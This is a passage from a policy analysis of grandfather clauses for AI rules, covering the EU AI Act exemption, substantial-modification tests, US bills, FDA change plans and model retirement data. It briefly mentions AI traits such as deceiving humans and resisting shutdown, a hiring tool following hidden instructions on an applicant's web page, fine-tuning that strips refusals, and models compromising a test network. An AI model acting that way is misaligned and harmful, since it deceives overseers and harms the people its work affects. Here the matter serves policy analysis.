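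But lawmakers did not accept that argument for public authorities, many of which run hospitals. They and their suppliers have until August 2030 to comply, and Recital 177 justifies the difference by "public accountability". That is a good reason to be stricter with the state, but it does not show that private users need an open-ended exemption. If a public hospital can replace or upgrade its software by 2030, a private one probably can too. A general deadline, with extensions available on application in hard cases, would have dealt with the continuity problem with less harm to the people the Act is supposed to protect.

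The exemption's effect depends on how long high-risk systems stay in use without a significant change. Hogan Lovells noted that AI develops so fast that older systems may soon be replaced or redesigned, which would end the exemption even without a deadline. But many high-risk systems do one specific job, the firm said, and their providers may see no reason to redesign them. It added that regulators could interpret "significant changes" broadly because the phrase is so vague. Vranken's prediction that a large part of these systems will never comply could be right, but nobody yet has the data to support it.

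### Are companies hurrying to launch?

Lagodinsky also told Soares that the timetable gives companies an incentive to launch before the rules start, and that this incentive is greatest for the riskiest systems because the most obligations apply to them. Vranken warned of a race to market before the end of 2027.

In theory, companies have an incentive to launch AI systems before the deadline, since launching a month early can spare them the cost of compliance for years. Gun makers similarly rushed to make assault weapons before the 1994 ban. An AI company can take advantage of the deadline much more cheaply than a gun maker could, because one sale is enough to exempt a type of system.

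But this argument is about what companies might do. There is no good evidence so far that any company has brought a launch forward, and neither critic named one that had. Both spoke in spring 2026, about 20 months before the first cut-off date, when a rush would have been early in any case.

The rush may be smaller than the one in 1994. Magazines did not need improving after the deadline, but a company that launches an unfinished AI product in November 2027 must either leave it unfinished or risk losing the exemption by improving it. Some customers will also prefer a product that has passed the assessment, because they worry about lawsuits or their own reputation. The exemption is probably worth most to companies with a simple, finished product that they don't expect to change much.

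Researchers could test this after December 2027 by counting launches month by month. If many more hiring systems launched in the autumn of 2027 than in the following spring, and AI products outside the high-risk category did not follow a similar pattern, the deadline would be the likely cause. Without a register of exempt systems, researchers would have to rely on company announcements, which would miss systems sold quietly to a single customer.

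### California, New York and China

Even without a grandfather clause, a law can leave out existing models by attaching a duty to an event that has already happened for them, such as their release.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly grandfathers models already in service. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model released in 2025 therefore needs no report unless its developer deploys a substantially modified version.

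Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on the release date. The largest developers have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents involving their models, including old ones, to the state. The gap for existing models is therefore fairly small, since the public misses only a document about the older model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, so it should treat existing models in much the same way.

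China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 list 23 AI technologies but exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This exemption is more practical than most, because an export control can't keep a file inside the country once people abroad have downloaded it. The government has not yet issued a final list. Meanwhile, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

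### The Sanders-Casar bill: a ban on possession

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No such system is for sale, so this ban may not affect existing models, but the rest of the bill probably would.

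The bill also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, and using a system only inside a company would count as deploying it. One of the traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

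The bill covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of when they were built. Sanders and Casar said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are traits the bill lists. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. This looks right on the main point, though individual models and words such as "greatly" are open to argument.

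Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is compatible with Reason's reading, because many smaller or more specialised systems have none of the listed traits.

A separate part of the bill would pause development of advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written its rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Since the pause is on development, a company could perhaps keep offering an existing large model with none of the listed traits during the pause, but it would need a charter afterwards.

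This is close to the opposite of the 1994 magazine law, because an early release would not protect a model. The closest equivalent among the magazine laws is California's possession ban. The bill would affect individuals as well as companies, because anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait would possess a prohibited system. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

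California gave magazine owners the option of altering their magazines, and the bill's sponsors may have intended something similar for AI. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have the new agency supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to resist shutdown commands. A company might then be able to keep an existing model by removing the prohibited capability. For superintelligence itself, the summary mentions only destruction. It also extends the definition of superintelligence to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, much as the 1994 Act covered readily convertible magazines.

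The bill has little chance of becoming law soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). If it does not pass, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar has since said that a narrower bill, against AI that designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress. Its drafters will have to decide whether to ban only new work of that kind or also the possession of existing models that can do it.

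## When an update turns an exempt AI system into a new one

Any exemption for existing AI systems needs a rule about how much change ends it. A magazine bought in 1994 was the same object in 2004, apart from wear and perhaps a new spring, but a hosted AI system may change every week while keeping its name and customers. Its provider can alter the weights, the standing instructions, the filters or the tools, and users may not notice.

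### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act exempts older high-risk systems until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", a phrase the Act does not define. It does define "substantial modification", and recital 177 describes the two as "equivalent in substance".

The definition is in Article 3(23), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. A change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

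- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed

A system that undergoes such a change counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

This definition fits exempt systems badly, because an exempt system never had a conformity assessment. Its provider had no occasion to list planned changes, and it is hard to see how a change could "affect" compliance with requirements the system never had to meet. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notices the same gap for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. (Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

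A strict reading fills the gap by treating every later change as unplanned, so any change that affects one of the requirements ends the exemption. On a more lenient reading, the exemption ends only if the system has become riskier than it was on the cut-off date or has acquired a different purpose. The words "in substance" favour the lenient reading, as does the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules. In Schnurr's summary of the Guide, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures.

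Not all lawyers accept that the two phrases mean the same thing. SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies that the test for losing the exemption depends specifically on the original design, and that they cannot simply apply standards from elsewhere in the Act. The wording of Article 111 gives this reading some support, but recital 177 directly supports treating the two phrases as equivalent.

*Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026. Until they appear, companies have to work from the Act's text, the Blue Guide and analogies with other products.

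### Changes planned in advance

A provider that does go through a conformity assessment can use it to allow for later updates. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider that documents monthly retraining and sets limits for accuracy can retrain every month without a new assessment, as long as accuracy stays within those limits.

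Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but covers more of the later updates.

The provider of an exempt system doesn't have this option. It could write a list of planned changes before the cut-off date and argue that the changes were part of the original design, but no regulator or outside body would have reviewed the list. A compliant system may therefore be easier to update than an exempt one, at least on the strict reading.

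### Six changes to a hiring system

The company in the earlier example again starts selling its applicant-ranking software in November 2027, but this time its only customers are private employers. In 2029 the company is considering six changes.

Suppose a security patch closes a hole through which outsiders could read applicants' files. The patch should not end the system's exemption, because under the Blue Guide software updates can count as maintenance as long as they do not affect compliance. Cybersecurity is one of the high-risk requirements, so on a very literal reading of Article 3(23) even an improvement "affects" compliance. But that reading would punish providers for repairs, and the Blue Guide is aimed at changes that increase risk. Larger updates are less certain to keep the exemption, because SRD Rechtsanwälte lists adjustments to the operating software among the changes that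 might end it.

**A new system prompt.** A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Changing it alters neither the model's weights nor the code. A new prompt that only shortens the software's explanations is surely harmless, but an instruction to prefer applicants without career breaks would lower the ranking of many people who had taken parental leave. Schnurr includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities in a list of changes that may alter a system's risks, and also describes an employer who adjusts scoring weights through a settings page that the vendor supplied. The risks may shift in that case even though no code or training data has changed, and it is unclear whether the employer has modified the design or merely used it.

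Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. If the company fine-tunes its model on the latest twelve months of applications, this looks like maintenance, because the data are of the same kind as before. But the new model may treat some groups of applicants slightly differently, and nobody has said how large a difference is too large. If the company adds attendance records and performance reviews, the change is much more likely to be substantial, because the system will judge people on information it was never tested with.

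**Swapping the underlying model.** The hiring software may be built on another company's general-purpose model, and a newer version of that model could rank applicants quite differently. For a system that has been through an assessment, whether the swap makes it a new system depends largely on whether the provider planned the change. An exempt system has no such plan, and the model is its core component, so the swap probably ends the exemption. If the model's developer retires the old version, the provider must either swap models or close the product. A developer could also change a hosted model without changing its name, and the provider might then lose its exemption without knowing it.

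**Adding web or code tools.** Suppose the software can now search the web for information about each applicant. It might confuse two people with the same name, or follow hidden instructions on a page that an applicant wrote. Schnurr gives external tools and greater autonomy as an example of a change that can affect compliance. One question in draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law, is whether an update opens new ways to attack a product, which web access plainly does. Adding web search should end the exemption. Adding a tool that only converts dates from one format to another shouldn't, but the AI Act has no list that separates the two kinds of tool.

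If the company starts selling the same software for deciding promotions, the design may not change. Article 111 mentions only changes in design, while recital 177 refers to "design or intended purpose". A court could follow the article and leave the exemption in place, or use the recital to read "design" as including purpose. The broader reading seems better, since the purpose determines who can be harmed and how. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed high-risk use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds it harder to classify an expansion within one use, such as from shop assistants to every job in the company.

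A provider's marketing can also give a system a new use. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertisements. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them.

Customers can make these changes too. If a supermarket substantially modifies its own copy, it takes on a provider's duties for that copy, while other employers presumably keep their exemption. If the provider substantially modifies a hosted system, the update normally reaches every customer, so they would all lose the exemption together.

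Unlike a rebuilt power plant, updated software can be returned exactly to its old version. It is unclear whether a provider can recover the exemption by undoing an update that a regulator has found significant. Article 111 applies the Act to systems that "are subject to" significant changes after the cut-off date, which suggests that one such change is enough to end the exemption. But a provider that restores the identical old files could reasonably argue that its design is the exempt one again.

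### The compute threshold for modified models

The test for general-purpose models, unlike the one for high-risk systems, includes a numerical threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not explain what kind of modification creates a new model. The European Commission tried to settle this in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

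Under those guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) uses computing power as an indicator of such a change, with a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, another company becomes a provider when it uses more than 2 × 10^24 operations to modify it.

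A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. It then uses one third of a fixed number:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model is in the Act's "systemic risk" class, for the most capable models
- about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for any other general-purpose model

In the example, if the original model is not in the systemic-risk class, a modifier who doesn't know its training figure faces a threshold about sixty times lower than one who does, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for the figure.

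The threshold is easy to apply but crude. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests while using far less than one third of the original training compute. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Anyone whose modification reaches it has to document only the modification, not the whole model.

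None of this applies to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it uses. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft had separated new versions of a model from new and distinct models, which needed their own documentation.

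Treating all later versions as one model does little harm here because the exemption has a deadline. A developer that released a model in June 2025 can keep improving it and still has until August 2027 to comply. After that, the broad definition helps the regulator, because the duties apply to every later version. But if the exemption never ended, the same definition would let a developer retrain an old model for years and keep every version outside the rule.

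Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) proposed a more generous rule: every modified version of an older model should share that model's grace period, whoever made the modification. The law firm thought it "farcical" to regulate a small adjustment to a model that was still outside the rules, and doubted that anyone could usefully document changes to an undocumented original. These objections are fair for small adjustments, and the one-third threshold largely meets them, but they are weaker when a company retrains an old model on a huge scale.

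### Why an owner might leave a known fault alone

If improving a system can end its exemption, the owner has a reason not to improve it. Suppose the hiring company learns that its software ranks older applicants too low. A repair would cost €20,000 and be worth €50,000 to the company in customer satisfaction. If a regulator considered the repair a significant change, the company would also have to spend €300,000 to comply with the Act.

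If the exemption were not at stake, the company would make the repair and gain €30,000. But losing the exemption would cost it €300,000, so the repair is not worth making if the chance that the regulator objects is above 10%. The company may therefore skip a repair that the law might well permit, because it doesn't know in advance whether the regulator will object.

The loss is also larger for an exempt system than for a compliant one. When a compliant product changes substantially, the Blue Guide lets the provider skip tests on the parts the change did not affect. An exempt product may have no earlier tests to reuse, so its provider may have to pay for the entire assessment.

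Other pressures discourage freezing. The hiring company still has to obey discrimination law, and customers may leave if a known fault goes unrepaired. These pressures are strongest for faults that outsiders can see, but an applicant ranked 200th has little chance of discovering that a fault put them there.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by stating that changes that only lower risk never end an exemption. But many updates are harder to classify because they help some people and hurt others. For example, a retrained model may make fewer mistakes overall but more about one group of applicants.

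### Small updates that add up

A lenient rule risks letting a provider replace the whole system gradually and keep the exemption, because no single update is large enough to count. An owner could have replaced every part of a magazine in much the same way.

Suppose each update changes the result for a random 3% of applicants, and results never change back. After ten updates, about 74% of applicants (0.97^10) would get the same result as under the original system, and 26% would get a different one. If regulators considered a 10% difference significant, the system would lose its exemption when compared with the original, but not if each version were compared only with the one before it.

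Whether an updated system stays exempt depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Each update differs by 3% from the version just before it, so the exemption lasts indefinitely if consecutive versions are compared. If each update is instead compared with the version in service on the cut-off date, the difference reaches 11.5% at the fourth update and the exemption ends.

The cut-off date is the natural baseline, though Article 111 does not name one. The exemption exists to protect systems as they were on that day, and recital 39 of the July amendment allows further sales only while the design stays the same. A fixed baseline does make providers more likely to stop updating their systems, since each harmless update uses up part of a limited allowance. A provider that had used 9 percentage points of its 10% allowance might refuse to release an update that customers needed.

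### How the FDA sorts changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this problem with medical devices for decades. Most moderate-risk devices need FDA clearance before they go on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use.

FDA guidance from 2017 turns this into a series of questions about a software change:

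1. Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm, or require new measures to control one?
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the company can record its reasoning and release the update. A "yes" to either of the others generally means a new submission. The company compares the updated device with the version the FDA last cleared, so small changes since then count together.

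The FDA can also approve changes before they happen. In December 2022 Congress gave it express authority to accept a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and set a minimum accuracy for each new version. If a version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. The maker can't use a plan to give the device a new intended use.

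There is little public evidence on how well this works. Companies decide for themselves whether a change is minor and keep the records in their own files, so outsiders can't count how often they class a large change as minor. Most of the plans for AI are also recent. In 2019 the FDA observed that the AI devices it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. Rules that discouraged updates could explain this, but makers may have preferred locked algorithms anyway because they are easier to test.

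A plan that covers updates to one device can also overlook their effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate. The alarm system was tested with the old scores, so it may then perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

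Regulators could fairly easily adapt the FDA's questions to AI systems that are exempt, and doing so would settle the case of the security patch. The FDA's change plans would be harder to copy, because they start from a device that the agency has already reviewed. The EU's own medical device rules are a closer precedent. They let devices certified under older law stay on sale during a transition if their makers did not change them significantly, and official guidance uses examples and a flowchart to show which software changes are significant. Schnurr recommends similar lists for the AI Act.

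### Proving which version ran when

Whatever the test, a regulator has to establish what the system was like on the cut-off date and what it is like now. For files, the best tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one number in a file of model weights produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

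A hash does not contain a date, so a provider that produces one in 2030 can prove it was calculated in 2027 only if it published the hash or lodged it with an independent party at the time. The hash must also cover more than the weights, because a new prompt or tool can change how a system behaves while the weights stay the same.

A hash doesn't record a system's purpose or design, so providers also need dated documents. SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to record, before the cut-off date, the kinds of data they use, the training methods, the technical setup, the decision thresholds and the business purpose. The firm also suggests keeping anonymised sample inputs that show how the system behaves. A regulator could rerun those samples years later and compare the results. Many models vary their answers slightly between runs, so only a clear difference would be good evidence that the system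 had changed.

| Evidence | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lodged before the cut-off date | Shows which files the provider had, but not which ones it used to answer customers | Lets anyone check whether a copy matches the original release |
| Version log | Useful if the provider cannot rewrite it later | Covers the developer's releases, but not what users do with their copies |
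| Dated design documents | Often the main evidence about prompts, filters and purpose | Cover the original release, but not the products that others build on it |
| Saved test inputs and results | Can reveal a large change, even if the provider denies it | Anyone can run the original again for comparison |

The main weakness for hosted models is that the stored files may not match what the service is running. The provider may keep the exempt version on a disk while customers receive answers from a newer one. It may also be running both, because, as Schnurr describes, companies often test an update on a random selection of users. A log would therefore have to record which version handled each request, and an outsider would need some way to check the log, such as chips that can attest to what they are running.

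Open-weight models are easier to identify and harder to supervise. The original files are public, often with a visible upload date, so nobody has to rely on the developer's word. But a hash cannot show when a particular user started using the model, because a copy made in 2031 has the same hash as one made in 2026. This matters much less under the EU's exemption, which applies to types of system, than it would under one for individual copies.

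A hash that doesn't match is also weak evidence of a substantial modification. Users often compress open-weight models to fit on smaller computers, which changes every file even if the model behaves almost as before. If a user instead connects the model to web search without changing the files, the hash still matches even though the system has changed a great deal.

Article 111 does not settle who must prove that a design is unchanged. Under the magazine ban, the government carried the burden of proof, which suited owners who had no paperwork. The provider of a hosted system holds nearly all the evidence, so there is a good case for making it prove its exemption. A small business that downloaded an open-weight model years ago may be in much the same position as a magazine owner without paperwork.

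## Whether exempt AI models would leave a long tail of unregulated capability

Critics of exemptions fear that capable AI models would stay outside a new rule for years, as pre-ban magazines stayed outside the 1994 ban. The argument has four premises:

1. Exempt models stay in use for years.
2. They remain capable enough to matter.
3. Their abilities can grow without ending the exemption.
4. No other law reaches them.

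Exempt models would leave a long tail of unregulated capability only if they stayed in use for some time and could do things that worried the regulator. Growing abilities and gaps in other laws could make a long tail worse, but they can't create one.

The argument that exempt models would leave a long tail of unregulated capability is weak for hosted models, because companies now usually withdraw them within two years. It is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, although the old open-weight models that people download most are small and have modest abilities.

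### How long companies keep hosted models running

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish the dates on which they shut down old models. Google gives release dates as well. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* mostly don't, but many of the model names they list contain a date, which is usually the release date or a few weeks before it. From these dates we can work out roughly how long each model was in service:

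| Model | Released, or date in its name | Shutdown | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second version) | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
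| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 |

The median is 14 months for the eleven retired Claude models with dated names, and 12 months for nine retired models from Google's Gemini 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 series. OpenAI keeps its models longer. Thirteen of its main text models from 2025 have a shutdown date so far, and their median is 18 months. (The final figure for that year may be higher, since any models without a date will have lasted longer.)

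Service lives have been getting shorter. The Claude 3 models of early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months, while the 2025 Claude models that Anthropic has retired lasted 12 to 14. Anthropic tells users that it has deprecated most models about a year after release. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model, will last only nine weeks. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, a newer model will answer all requests for Argon from 15 December.

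Google has treated Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way since 1 December, so the table lists December as its shutdown month. A product built on the old model keeps working but now runs on a different model, which could put the product's exemption in doubt.

These dates make the EU's grace period for general-purpose models, which ends in August 2027, less important than it looks. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have shut down all the main text models they offered in August 2025, and Google plans to have shut down most of its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2025, is an exception so far.

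A model retired on one platform can remain available on another. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on 20 April 2026, but Google's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 23 August as the end date for existing customers on Google's cloud. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026, but a reply to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum gave 31 March as the end of standard deployments on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI plans to serve two later versions of GPT-4o to developers until 14 January 2027, and says customers can sometimes buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

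Companies may also keep the weights of models they retire. Anthropic has promised to do so and hopes to make its retired models publicly available again at some point. A model that came back after five years would still be exempt if the exemption depended only on when the company first deployed it.

A more serious objection is that companies chose these dates when they had no exemption to protect. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. If new models needed an expensive assessment and old ones didn't, a company might keep the old ones running longer, as the owners of exempt power plants did. This probably wouldn't happen much with general chatbots, whose users would leave for a rival's better model. It seems more likely for a product that does one narrow job well enough.

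### Most users leave before the shutdown

GPT-4o was less than two years old when OpenAI announced that it would leave ChatGPT. By then the model accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but it is a small share for what had been the main model.

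Developers may switch even faster. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that lets developers send requests to many models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's traffic halved every six weeks, only about 0.25% would remain after a year. But the gateway makes switching easy, so its customers probably switch more often than a bank or a hospital would.

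This turnover extends to open-weight models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models handled 56% of the text passing through the same gateway in August 2026. If their users were staying with old models, most of the gateway's traffic could hardly be on such new ones.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to services that run open-weight models for their customers, and found some customers still using older versions alongside newer ones. The data cover a single period, so they can't show how quickly the old versions are falling out of use. The paper suggests that customers are more likely to keep a version they have already built into a product.

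Scientists also keep models longer than Vercel's customers do. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. It defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. Models from 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and models from 2023 after about 18 months. Lifespans shrank by 23% with each later release year, so a model from 2023 would last less than half as long as one from 2020 (0.77^3 is about 0.46).

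Trišović found that open and closed models from the same year had similar lifespans. If that is right, scientists mostly abandon old models because better ones appear, not because a company switches them off. The sample is small, though, and a lifespan that ends at half the peak leaves out the tail, which matters most for an exemption.

Papers also appear some time after the work they describe. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that a third of the papers citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that, by June 2026, 71.6% of the papers that used the big providers' closed models relied on at least one deprecated model. This is weak evidence of continued use, because many of those researchers presumably used the models before the companies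 deprecated them.

Products built on a hosted model can't outlive it unchanged. Make, which sells software for automating office work, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date unless they switched to another model. Switching models would probably end an exempt high-risk product's exemption, so products built on hosted models tend to come under the rule when those models are retired. A company that wants to keep an exempt product unchanged for ten years has a good reason to build it on open weights instead.

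### The open-weight models people still download

Developers publish most open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website that counts downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's own report on January to August 2026, none of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022.

Developers downloaded one popular older model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so a search engine can find others with a similar meaning. It can't hold a conversation or write a program. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* explains that downloads concentrate on older, smaller and more stable models because companies have already built them into working products.

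The figures by model size, measured in number of weights, support the same conclusion. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. The all-time count favours models available for longest, but even during 2026 models above 70 billion weights received only 3% of downloads. Scientists use somewhat larger models than those that dominate downloads. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, models with seven or eight billion weights make up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models whose size is known.

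Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts, and *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* averaged over seven million downloads a day, far more than people could plausibly have made by hand. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) removes duplicate downloads from its counts. Downloads can also understate use, because a company that downloads a large model once and runs it for five years adds only one to the total. *The ATOM Report* (2026) therefore also tracks derivatives, new models that people make by altering an existing one.

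Larger recent models remain popular for at least a year after release. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that developers downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025. They counted downloads only up to a year after each model's release, so we can't infer anything about later years.

Whether these exempt models amount to the long tail critics fear depends on the rule's purpose. A sentence-matching model from 2022 is irrelevant to a rule meant to stop models from helping people attack computer networks, however many products contain it. But the same model could be ranking job applicants' CVs, so if the rule is meant to protect them, the exemption could leave them at risk even though the model is old and small.

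### Twenty-eight points behind and no less capable

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, the group found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

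Suppose a rule takes effect when the best model scores 174, and that model is exempt. If the trend continues, the best new model will score about 202 two years later, and the exempt model will be 28 points behind. But the exempt model will still score 174, and it will still be able to do everything it could do on the cut-off date, just as well.

The gap at any time is the gap on the cut-off date plus 14 points for each year since:

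| Exempt model | Gap at the cut-off date | Gap after 14 months | Gap after two years | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading hosted model | 0 | 16 | Probably retired | Probably retired |
| An open-weight model six months behind the leader | 7 | 23 | 35 | 77 |

The five-year figure depends on a trend that is only two years old, so it is little more than a guess.

An exempt model becomes less dangerous as it falls behind newer models if the danger depends on outpacing an opponent. For example, an old model that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to criminals once defenders have used newer models to find and repair the same flaws. The danger also fades if people stop using old models. But some harms don't depend on outpacing an opponent. If a model could give a novice useful help with a dangerous biological agent in 2026, newer models won't make that help useless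 in 2028.

A large gap can even make an exempt model more attractive to people who want to misuse it. A person with an innocent task will normally choose the best model available, but someone whose request the newer, regulated models refuse may prefer a model that is 28 points behind and complies.

### What a few months' delay would exempt

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that OpenAI's two newest models both compromised an entire simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

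The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But the comparison between the models is still informative, and progress has been fast. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

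OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 Sol to its customers in the summer of 2026, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. An exemption with a cut-off date at the end of August would have covered Sol but not Astra. Moving the cut-off three months later, to the end of November, would have added Astra, the first exempt model able to take over the institute's hardest network.

Postponing a cut-off date exempts more capable AI systems, though legislators often treat it as a minor concession to industry. When the EU postponed its date for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, it also exempted systems built on models from those extra months, a gain of about 19 points on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of progress. The date mattered much less for magazines because they were not improving.

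Hosted models with these abilities would keep their providers' safeguards unless the providers removed them, and providers would probably retire the models within two years. An open-weight release at the same level would have neither limit. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading hosted ones, so a legislator can't rule out an open-weight model reaching a given level just before the cut-off date.

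### Old models with new tools

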